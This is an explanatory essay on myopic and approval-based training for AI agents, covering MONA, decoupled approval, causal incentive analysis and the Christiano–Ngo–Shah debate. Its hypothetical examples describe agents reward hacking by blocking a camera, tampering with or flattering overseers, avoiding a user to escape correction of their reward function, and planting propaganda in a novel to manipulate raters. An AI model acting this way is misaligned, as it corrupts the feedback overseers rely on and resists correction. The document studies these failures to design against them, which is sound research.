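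At the start of the game, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that greedily maximizes a randomly chosen score for its first action will go down one time in five. If every action except going down killed the player, this agent would still go down only one time in five, so it would usually die. Most reward functions based on later outcomes would instead make it go down and live. When the reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000, the agent also strongly tends to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it than inside. Turner and Tadepalli write that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful."

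The difficulty for the greedy proposal is that an agent trained on random scores is not useful. A useful overseer has some outcome in mind and scores actions by how well they lead to it. Suppose the overseer at the fork values the three rooms at random, looks ahead, and scores each turn by the best room it leads to. Going right now gets the higher score two times out of three, and the greedy agent follows the scores. The agent again tends to keep its options open, although it still looks only one step ahead.

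How far the instrumental incentive returns depends on the overseer's foresight. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks to play Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whichever of the rewards they consider it is trained on. Similarly, an overseer who cannot foresee anything beyond the first room will give no credit for reaching later ones. Human overseers have some foresight. They may also rate an action lower because they object to the action itself. This is the kind of fact about how approval arises that Turner asked for, and the theorems do not cover it.

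### How errors add up

Real scores contain mistakes, and a standard identity shows what those mistakes cost. Let π be the policy the agent actually follows. Its loss compared with the best policy is

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = expected sum of γᵗ × [−A\*(sₜ, aₜ)] over all steps t

The agent's total loss is the discounted sum of what it gives up at each step, in the states it actually visits. We can derive this by separating the first step from the rest. The first action loses −A\*(s₀, a₀), and the agent then faces the same comparison in s₁, discounted by γ. Repeating the split gives the sum. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives a version that compares any two policies, and cites Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, as its source.

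The sum is easy to check in Camera Dropbox. Pushing the first box straight in is worth 0.99 to an overseer who wants one box delivered. If the agent blocks the camera first, delivery takes five steps and is worth 0.95. Stepping right and pushing the second box down each lose 0.02, because each adds two moves. The last three moves return the agent to the first box and push it in. They lose nothing, because they are the best moves available at that point. The losses add up to 0.04, the difference between 0.99 and 0.95, as the identity requires.

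The step right is only 0.02 worse than the direct push, so the overseer would reverse their ranking by overrating the step right and underrating the direct push by slightly more than 0.01 each. Two such reversals are enough to block the camera. But if the best action in every state leads by more than twice the overseer's largest error, the greedy agent always chooses the best action.

In general, let every Q-value be wrong by at most e. The greedy agent picks an action b over the truly best action only if b's estimated value is at least as high. At worst, the overseer has overrated b by e and underrated the best action by e, so the real difference is at most 2e. The identity adds up these losses with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, whose sum is 1/(1 − γ). The total loss is therefore at most

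2e / (1 − γ)

Singh and Yee proved this bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). They built on, and slightly tightened, a similar result for state values that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. With an error of 0.1, the bound is 2 when γ is 0.9 and 20 when γ is 0.99.

The worst case can occur. Suppose a machine has two buttons and γ is 0.99. The good button gives a reward of 0.2 per press and the bad one gives none, and neither changes the machine. Pressing the good button forever is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20. Pressing the bad button once and the good one after that is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. If the overseer underrates the good button by 0.1 and overrates the bad one by 0.1, errors of only about half a percent, both get an estimate of 19.9. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way presses the bad button forever and loses all 20 points.

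A uniform bound on errors rules out a single disastrous choice. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the agent can never lose more than 0.2 in long-run value through any one action. It can still do great harm through many small steps that each look acceptable. The guarantee also requires the error bound e to be small everywhere, including for actions whose effects the overseer cannot see. Singh and Yee point out that nobody can calculate e without knowing the optimal values. They offer a substitute that a program can calculate or estimate from rewards and successive value estimates, but the program cannot observe an overseer's hidden reward.

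They also warn that a policy can fail completely and still lose little discounted return. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 60 steps away and γ is 0.9, the best policy has a discounted return of 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0, which is only about 0.002 less.

People often rate an action by how much it improves on what the agent currently does, as MacGlashan and colleagues found in a study with a virtual dog. Acting greedily on these advantages cannot make the policy worse if they are exact, but it can if they contain errors. The trainer has watched the states that the old policy visits, while the identity sums losses over the states that the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford proposed mixing in only a small share of the greedy policy at each update. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the greedy policy's actions are on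 average 0.4 better in the states the old policy visits, measured on a scale of average reward per step. Their formula then sets the share at 1 percent and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.02 on the same scale. A learner that switches entirely to the greedy policy has no such guarantee.

So far, these results give no reason to prefer scoring actions over specifying rewards. If every specified reward is wrong by at most 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the return of any policy changes by at most 10. The policy that looks best can then be at most 20 points worse than the true best, the same limit as before. Scoring actions may even be harder for the overseer, because long-run values can be a hundred times as large as single rewards, so keeping errors within 0.1 takes much greater relative precision. Comparing actions within a state makes this somewhat easier, since any error common to all of them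 cancels out.

The difference appears when errors are large but rare. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 100 points in one state, 50 steps away, and all other rewards are accurate. For an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99, those points are worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61, at the start, so it will give up nearly that much real reward to reach that state. If an overseer's scores are wrong only in that state, a greedy agent has no reason to go there, because the scores along the way are correct. By the identity, it loses something only if its normal route passes through that state.

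That advantage disappears if the overseer trusts the sensor when looking ahead. The overseer then gives every step toward the sensor a higher score, and the greedy agent walks there as directly as an ordinary agent would. A greedy policy therefore protects better against isolated errors than against a mistaken belief that affects the overseer's judgment of many actions.

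## Causal analyses of incentives to tamper with feedback

The error bounds above treat the errors in a score as fixed. An agent that can influence its overseer, or the computer that records the ratings, can also create errors. Whether it gains by doing so depends on which of its effects count toward its score. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work this out.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

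A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices, *utility nodes* for the quantities it tries to maximize, and the remaining nodes for other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one node can directly affect another.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to find posts the user likes, not to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

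To separate these two routes, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility could change were X alone to behave as though the agent had decided differently.

Suppose a user clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5. An inflammatory post is less appealing in itself, which subtracts 0.1, but it inflames the user's opinions, which adds 0.2. The user therefore clicks on it with probability 0.6, so it is the better choice for a system that maximizes clicks. If the user saw the inflammatory post but kept the opinions the calm one would have left, the probability would be 0.4. The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 comes entirely through the user's opinions, so the system has an incentive to control them.

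Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision permits such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The lack of a chain rules out an incentive whatever the probabilities and utilities are, but when a chain exists, only some probabilities and utilities may produce an incentive, and the real ones may not be among them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses diagrams only to rule incentives out. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and the definition ignores side effects, so a system could transform its users' opinions without having an incentive to do so, as long as the change added nothing to its utility.

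In the recommender, the chain disappears if the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The posts still change the user's opinions, but this no longer increases the reward. The user model must predict what the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

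### What the one-step objective removes

In state sₜ, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent picks the action a that maximizes

r(sₜ, a) + expected value of γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A MONA agent instead maximizes

rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a)

As before, the two parts are the immediate reward, rᴵ, and the overseer's estimate of future prospects, rᴬ.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares the causal diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state leads to the next one and to a reward, and every reward is a utility node. A chain runs from the present action through any later state to that state's reward, so the agent can gain from controlling any of these later states and rewards. In the MONA diagram, the action still affects every later state, but the only utility nodes are the current reward rᴵ and approval rᴬ, and no arrows lead to them from later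 states. The agent can therefore gain from controlling the current state, reward and approval, but not anything later.

In Camera Dropbox, pushing a box in front of the camera still lets the agent score a second time, but the agent does not maximize those later points when choosing whether to push the box there.

The word "current" is ambiguous here. In the objective, sₜ is the state in which the agent chooses, which its action cannot change. But the proof has an arrow from the action to the state, so the state that the agent can gain from controlling must be the one its action immediately produces. That state contains very little if a step is a single move on a grid, but it may include the overseer's inbox and the database that stores the ratings if a step is an hour of work on a company's computers.

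The theorem also leaves the incentive to control the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

### Tampering within a single step

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study this remaining incentive with a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. This adds two things to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. At each step, the agent asks the overseer about an action k, and the overseer's true feedback is δ(s, k). But the agent sees only a recorded version, which may depend on the state s′ that the environment has reached by then:

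recorded feedback = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

Suppose the overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 5 to whatever score the system records. An ordinary greedy learner gets feedback on each action after taking it, so it receives 1 for working and 5 for tampering. It learns to tamper, even though it considers only the current step and the overseer's true judgment is correct.

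The learner's choice depends on both the size of the bonus and the chance of getting it. If tampering succeeded only one time in ten, the expected bonus would be 0.5 and the learner would still choose to work. The bonus would then have to exceed 10 for it to choose tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if some action makes a particular next state more likely than the best action does, a large enough bonus in that state will make a greedy learner prefer that action to the best one.

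One remedy is for the overseer to rate a written proposal before the agent acts, so that the action's effects cannot change its rating. This requires a person to be available at every step, which makes it impractical for most training. The agent can also still write a misleading proposal.

### How decoupled approval works

*Decoupled approval* gets a similar result without making the agent wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training changes the probability only of the action the overseer rated. In the example, this gives four possible combinations of executed and rated actions.

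| | Overseer rates working | Overseer rates tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 1 | 0 |
| Agent tampers | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary greedy learner receives only two of these results, 1 for working and 5 for tampering. A decoupled learner can receive all four. If it tampers with probability p, the average recorded rating is 1 + 5p for working and 5p for tampering. Tampering adds the same expected amount, 5p, to both ratings, so the averages still differ by the true gap of 1. If p is 0.2, for example, the averages are 2 and 1.

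Uesato and colleagues prove the same thing for policy gradients, a common training method that changes a policy's parameters θ in proportion to

recorded feedback × ∇ log π(k | s)

The second factor, ∇ log π(k | s), is the direction that makes the rated action k more likely. The expected update has one part from true approval and one from the offset. Because the policy chooses k independently of the action it carries out, the offset part equals the average offset times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The latter average is always 0 because the action probabilities add up to 1.

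In the example, let θ be the log-odds of working. With decoupling, the expected update to θ is p(1 − p), or +0.16 when p is 0.2, which makes working more likely. Without decoupling, it is −4p(1 − p), or −0.64, which makes tampering more likely. The offset cancels only on average, so an individual update can still make tampering more likely. Larger offsets also make learning noisier.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that a learner that stores a score for each action will eventually learn the correct differences between the scores, provided it corrects for how often it asks about each action. Without this correction, the score of a frequently rated action adjusts to the current offset sooner than the other scores do, and the learner can settle on tampering.

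This can work without the overseer recognizing tampering, but it requires the overseer to accurately judge an action that the agent may never carry out. That can be harder than judging an action whose results are visible.

Myopic training removes an agent's incentive to seek out places where tampering is possible, while decoupling removes its incentive to tamper once there. In a simulated 3D world, greedy learners with decoupling tampered less often than greedy learners without it.

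### When the offset depends on the question

The proofs assume that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*, meaning that in each state it adds a fixed amount to the recorded feedback, regardless of which action the overseer is rating. An example is a button that adds 5 to the next rating.

Persuasion usually does not change the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Suppose the agent can tamper by sending a message that convinces the overseer that such messages are valuable, which Uesato and colleagues call a *self-aggrandizing action*. Sending it adds 5 to the rating of sending it again and nothing to the rating of working. If the agent sends the message with probability p, the average rating is 5p for sending it and 1 for working, so decoupled training discourages the message when p is below 0.2 and reinforces it when p is above 0.2. An agent that often flatters the overseer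 at the start of training could therefore get worse, while one that rarely does would improve. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that decoupling can still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions.

Capturing the overseer can violate the assumption in a different way. If the agent forces the overseer to answer 5 to every question, the true gap of 1 becomes 0 in the feedback. Decoupled training then doesn't favor capture, but it can't teach the agent that working was better either. If a captured overseer instead prefers whatever the agent is already doing, the feedback is self-aggrandizing again.

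### Six ways to construct approval

Theorem 3.1 also relies on approval given without waiting to see what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer gets the score | What could earn undeserved approval |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | An action whose help the overseer overestimates |
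| Predict how useful the action is if the agent continues | An action whose usefulness the overseer overestimates |
| Delegate the prediction to a stronger forecaster | A trick that the forecaster foresees but doesn't mention |
| Finish the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and use the resulting reward | A trick that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Have the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
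| Replay the full episode in reality and calculate its return | Any trick that works in reality |

The first method is the most restrictive because the overseer must be able to finish the task without the agent. The second uses the fact that judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

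The third method adds foresight but also creates a new problem of trust. Suppose the overseer runs a prediction market on how many points the robot in Camera Dropbox will score. A trader who notices that a box could block the camera has good reason to bet that the robot will score two points if it steps to the right. The market price then rises, accurately forecasting the flawed reward, and the overseer approves the step without learning why the price rose.

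In the fourth method, the agent can set up a trick and nudge the overseer into completing it. Replacing the overseer with a frozen copy of a model creates a similar vulnerability, and doing so brought back reward hacking in one of Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments. With the last two methods, the agent can complete the trick itself.

Waiting for the outcome before giving approval adds an arrow to the causal diagram from later states to the current approval. This restores the chain that Theorem 3.1 had removed, in which the action affects later states and those states affect the action's own score. If the later states are simulated, the chain runs through the simulation instead. The agent still gains from setting up anything that raises its score in the simulation, and if the simulator is faithful, most of the tricks that work in the real world will work there too.

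Even slight dependence on outcomes can reverse the choice between two actions with nearly equal foresight scores. In the Camera Dropbox example, the direct push scores 0.99 by either foresight or recorded return, while the step right scores 0.97 by foresight and 1.91 by the recorded return of the completed trick. If the overseer gives the recorded return a weight of w and foresight a weight of 1 − w, the step right scores 0.97 + 0.94w, which exceeds 0.99 once w is above about 0.02.

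Some feedback about results would still be useful. In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, one of the paper's senior researchers, recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. This could prevent simple mistakes, such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table. It is compatible with the theorem, which already allows an incentive to control the immediate result. But the overseer would then rate the action after it is taken, so the action can corrupt the rating. Rating the action beforehand prevents this, but the overseer can't take the result into account.

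*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* began to explore the range of methods with learned overseers. One overseer subtracts the predicted probability of reward hacking from the predicted probability of intended behavior. Training it requires someone who can already label episodes as hacked, so it loses part of MONA's original appeal, which was preventing hacks that nobody can detect.

### Looking several steps ahead

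Farquhar and colleagues also consider *M-step myopia*, in which the agent maximizes its expected rewards over a window of M steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end. Unlike discounting, this can count nearby rewards in full while giving no direct weight to rewards beyond the window.

Suppose the Camera Dropbox overseer sees no further value once one box is in the hole. Pushing a box straight in is worth 0.99. An agent that looks eight steps ahead values the blocking route at only 0.92, because it sees only the first box score, so it pushes the box straight in. An agent that looks nine steps ahead also sees the second box score and values the blocking route at 1.91. The eight-step agent is not safe in every position, however. If a random move takes it one cell to the right, the second box comes within its window and it follows the rest of the blocking route.

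Longer windows also make the agent's choice at one step depend on what it will do at later steps. Suppose an agent counts rewards for today and tomorrow only, with no approval at the end. It can enter room A or room B today, for no immediate reward. Room B gives 0.5 points tomorrow. In room A, the agent can either take 1 point tomorrow or take nothing and receive 10 the day after. Tomorrow, its window will include the 10 points, so it will wait for them. Today, it counts only the 0 points it would get tomorrow in room A, so it chooses room B. If the 10-point reward did not exist, it would choose room A.

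A reward beyond the agent's window has changed its current choice by changing what it expects to do later. The agent even has a reason to keep its future self away from that reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably less dangerous than ordinary long-horizon optimization, but they find its effects hard to predict. A one-step objective avoids the problem because later actions do not contribute to that objective.

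A longer horizon does not always mean more reward either. In a small example from the MONA paper, a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a lower total.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* instead defines the objective as the sum of approval over every step in the window. With a window of four steps, the agent can gain by corrupting the overseer now and collecting inflated approval on the next three steps. With this objective, lengthening the window therefore brings back incentives to tamper with later feedback, even if the environment gives no reward.

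### Frozen, live and retrained scorers

The incentive to corrupt a scorer also depends on when the scorer can change. A *frozen* scorer is a model whose parameters stay fixed while the agent trains. If the agent cannot access the computer that stores those parameters, its actions cannot affect its score by changing them. The agent can still exploit the scorer's existing mistakes or give it misleading input.

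A *live* scorer, such as a person watching the agent, can change during a step, so the agent has an incentive to influence that person's current rating, as in the corrupt-feedback example. An agent that maximizes total approval also gains from making the person rate more generously in later steps, but a one-step agent does not.

A *retrained* scorer learns from data that the agent helped to produce, so the agent's actions today affect the approval it receives tomorrow. A one-step agent's objective does not include tomorrow's approval, but the training process as a whole may still favor actions that raise later scores.

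*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth a full point more. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect. A simple policy-gradient learner learned to defect, but a learner that stored a score for each action kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

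The cause was a correlation in the learner's data. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and mostly defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its earlier moves therefore made cooperation look better.

Cooperation also emerged when Krueger and colleagues trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Each learner still used a discount factor of 0, but selection favored learners that had improved their own later rounds.

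The same could happen with approval. If flattery makes an overseer more generous for weeks, and the developers retrain the scorer on those ratings, an agent that often flatters will tend to receive high scores when it flatters. Developers who keep whichever version has the highest average approval would also favor the flattering agent. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect in their game by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another learner, but the method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

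### Indifference and protection

Even a successful design may only make the agent indifferent to its feedback channel. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

A greedy agent will therefore follow scores that someone or something else has corrupted. If a software fault adds 5 to the score for deleting files and leaves other scores unchanged, the agent deletes files. Decoupling doesn't help, because the fault favors one particular action. The agent also has no reason to report or repair the fault unless the overseer's scores favor doing so, and those scores may be corrupted too.

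An incentive to protect feedback can also lead an agent to avoid correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid where the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent visits its user, who corrects the function. One type of long-horizon agent judges all future events by its current reward function. It foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Another type plans as though its later self will keep the same aims. It has no reason to avoid the user, accepts the correction when it comes, and gathers diamonds. Because this agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it lets the user repair the function but would also let an accident damage it.

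*Path-specific objectives* create this sort of indifference more selectively. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that designers mark part of the environment as *delicate*, such as a user's preferences or the machinery that produces rewards. The agent still plans over many steps, but its objective leaves out any benefit that comes through the delicate part. The designers calculate this objective by substituting the values the delicate part would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

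In one of their examples, a person blocks a short path to an ice cream worth 10 points, and a longer path leads to a melted one worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its plan as though the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing from pushing and takes the longer path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

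MONA, by contrast, removes the incentive to control any later state, so designers don't have to know in advance which parts of the state are delicate. Path-specific objectives keep more of the agent's own planning, but require a good estimate of how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. Experiments alone generally cannot provide that estimate over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Decoupled approval and frozen preference models are special cases of path-specific objectives.

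The approach's safety depends on a condition called *stability*, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to seriously harm it. The researchers found that this condition failed in a simulated recommender where users grew to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences, but even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

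## The dispute over approval-directed agents and myopic training

The causal analyses take the overseer's scores as given. They don't address whether anyone can produce scores good enough to train a useful agent, or whether such scores would reintroduce the dangers of ordinary reinforcement learning in another way. Researchers have debated both questions since 2014, mostly in essays and their comment sections, so the evidence consists of arguments and hypothetical examples.

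### Hugh and Arthur

In the essay now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained his proposal using an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur usually predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, so one Hugh can oversee many agents. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend hours, with computers and assistants, on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment. But Arthur acts on an idea only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

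Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggested penalizing needless caution only slightly. If Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.995 instead of 0, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

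Christiano argued that this design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and someone soon notices. An agent given a slightly wrong goal may instead hide the problem, because a correction would interfere with that goal. Arthur accepts any correction that Hugh would approve of. The same reasoning covers shutdown. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considered an agent with strong instructions to turn off that believes it could serve its users better by continuing. It turns off anyway if its user would rate that higher.

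That later essay also argued that actions are much easier to judge than outcomes. To say how good a possible future is, a person might have to evaluate billions of years of history. Suppose instead that an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence indicates a 70 percent chance that the diamond is in the left box. An overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will also favor the left box. The overseer can therefore train the AI to choose sensibly without knowing anything the AI doesn't, even if the diamond turns out to be in the other box.

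An AI that has read every document in a company has a great deal of evidence its overseer lacks, and Christiano treated it as an open question whether AI assistants could close such gaps. He also worried that Arthur, the agent, might develop goals internally while predicting the ratings of Hugh, the overseer. And if real people supply the ratings, an agent might find actions so well optimized for approval that just seeing them distorts a person's judgment.

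### What a predictor might learn about people

Christiano expected his design to tolerate errors in Arthur's understanding of Hugh. In another essay on Arbital, he compared the correct interpretation of human preferences to a point inside a huge crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask users what they want and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the correct interpretation. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they won't approve of an action that kills them.

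Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thought a system that predicts human approval might learn a general rule, such as "people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility", but with values and probabilities slightly different from human ones. The system could then predict that people would approve of an action that kills them, because that action maximizes expected utility under the values and probabilities it learned.

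Christiano objected that a human would find this prediction comically bad. He thought the real question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. His reply is convincing for murder, since almost any data about people would count against the rule, but less so for an action whose harm takes years to appear, because the raters may have missed it too. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, commented that the crater offers more protection to an agent that samples from typical human actions than to one that searches for the highest rating. A search can turn up extreme cases that nobody foresaw.

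### Who has to look ahead

In 2020, Richard Ngo focused on how developers train an agent rather than how the finished agent chooses actions. He argued that myopic training on approval would make agents much harder to train without making them clearly safer. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, defended myopic training in a long exchange with him.

Ngo first objected that training on approval requires too much foresight from people. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could learn from whether it won, which a simple program can calculate. To train it on approval, someone would have had to understand the advantages of each move in advance. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

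The problem also arises when an agent writes an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer who can't tell whether the email is good can give it a reward of 0 and wait. If the reply shows that the email worked, the overseer rewards the agent then, and training assigns some of the credit to writing the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to score the email when the agent sends it, before seeing any reply.

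Shah agreed that this would be a serious handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But someone has to predict long-run effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. He didn't want to leave those predictions to the agent without some reason to trust that it would choose what people consider good.

He wanted the overseer to do it with help from AI. In *iterated amplification*, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants, and the combined answers help train the next assistant. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, so the judge and one debater can together oversee the other. Such an overseer may be more capable than the agent but too slow to do the agent's work. Shah conceded that if developers want an agent more capable than its overseer, they have to rely on good behavior carrying over to cases the overseer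 can't judge. He didn't expect myopic training to help much with that.

Ngo also thought iterated amplification was important, but saw no reason for the amplified overseer to give approval instead of rewards. He accepted that plans lasting decades require predictions under either method. For shorter tasks, he expected most training to take place in simulation, where developers can easily let events play out. Developers could also reward a deployed agent for the results of what it did a week or a month earlier.

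His argument has less force where no outcome is available. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for directly supervising a system's reasoning steps, and gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples of tasks where this has an advantage. For a forecast about the year 2100, for instance, an overseer gains nothing by waiting for the result instead of judging the forecast now.

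### Berries and power

Suppose a reward function gives an agent points for collecting berries. Over a long horizon, the agent gains from acquiring land, money and influence, because these help it collect more berries. Shah argued that approval almost never creates incentives to pursue such things unless the human thinks the agent should. Ngo replied that an overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power, provided the overseer predicts the consequences correctly.

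Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. But Ngo pointed out that an overseer who can notice a takeover attempt can also penalize it in a reward function.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed to a difference that remains even if both overseers are equally observant. An agent trained on one-step approval gains nothing from preparing to fool the overseer later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

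Alexander Turner imagined two agents that are supposed to give him a fun day. One maximizes an imperfect measure of his fun and takes over the world to do so. The other takes the actions that he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. To take over the world, the second agent would need his approval for many actions, each of which he judges without reference to any overall score. Turner doubted that so many nearly independent judgments would add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo argued that the judgments were not independent, because Turner would ask the same question about every action.

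The risk depends heavily on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a dangerous plan needs ten steps, and the overseer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer approves all ten steps about once in ten billion attempts. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that the overseer holds one mistaken belief that makes all ten look good, the overseer approves the whole plan one time in ten. Collecting berries seems closer to the second case, because an overseer who believes that a berry business should grow will approve of borrowing, hiring and buying land for the same reason. Turner granted that he would disapprove of actions that break the agent, so it would pursue at least some instrumental aims.

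Shah thought the main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. He believed they can. Most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he doubted that they first predict and compare the outcomes. An overseer who judged actions this way might reject a step toward power no matter how many berries it would yield. Ngo thought people mostly do judge by outcomes, and that anyone training a competitive agent would have to.

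Both could be right about different steps. Scruples may stop an agent from stealing a neighbor's land but not from buying it. The studies of human raters can't settle this, because none of them tested such steps.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo accepted that myopic training weakens the incentive to seek chances to tamper with feedback, but he doubted this would matter much in practice. With basic precautions, changing the code of a training run is so difficult that an agent is very unlikely to do it by accident. An agent that succeeds probably meant to, so he thought developers should concentrate on preventing that intention. Influencing a human overseer is easier to learn, because an agent can do it slightly, receive a slightly higher score, and gradually do it more.

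His main example is an agent that learns to write bestselling novels. Its developers let it submit only one paragraph at a time because they assume a single paragraph can't manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel with pro-AI propaganda spread across many paragraphs, then submits the first paragraph.

The opening may be harmless, but the overseer has to score it by how well the finished book would do. The overseer therefore predicts the remaining paragraphs and reads the prediction, which includes the propaganda. The propaganda has some effect, so the overseer scores the opening slightly higher than it otherwise would. Training then reinforces the reasoning behind the opening, which was a plan to manipulate the overseer. The training is still myopic because no later score affected the update, but the later paragraphs influenced the opening's score through the overseer's forecast.

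Ngo considered two ways the overseer might avoid being manipulated. The first is to predict that the book will contain propaganda without working out what it says. But the propaganda may be part of what would make the book a bestseller, and an overseer who ignores the details can't tell whether it is. The second is to skip the manipulative passages, but overseers who could recognize these in advance wouldn't need myopic training to protect them.

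The forecast might also be too rough to reproduce the propaganda. In that case, Ngo argued, it is also too rough for the overseer to reward other plans that depend on details. To train an agent to build a rocket, an overseer must recognize that a particular bolt will be needed months later. Ngo thought that engineering generally requires more precision than persuasion does, so an overseer who can foresee enough to supervise the rocket is probably also vulnerable to the propaganda.

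The rocket example is less decisive than it looks. An overseer can approve a design and then approve each bolt for matching it, without foreseeing every bolt. With a novel, the overseer could score an opening by what a competent writer might make of it. Farquhar and colleagues favor a similar way of giving approval, in which the overseer never sees what the agent does next. The agent then gets no credit for propaganda that it has planned but the overseer hasn't imagined.

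The agent also earns nothing for a brilliant ending that only it has thought of, so Ngo's point about competitiveness still holds. The agent could submit an outline to get credit for the ending, but the outline alone might persuade the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the novel-writing example doesn't apply to agents that only imitate an overseer, because nobody scores their actions by their consequences.

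### Rating after the fact

Shah suggested that overseers could avoid some of the disadvantage by letting the agent finish and then rating each of its actions separately. Ngo called this *semi-myopia*. The training rule still reinforces each action only by its own score, but the overseer gives that score after seeing what happened.

In the email example, an overseer may lower the score of a polite-looking email after the customer's reply shows that it caused offense. If the customer is delighted instead, the overseer may raise the score without noticing that the email promised a discount the company can't give.

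Ngo pointed out that this restores the incentive for long manipulative plans, as copying the recorded return does in Camera Dropbox. If a series of actions convinces the overseer that the final result is wonderful, every action in the series gets a high score.

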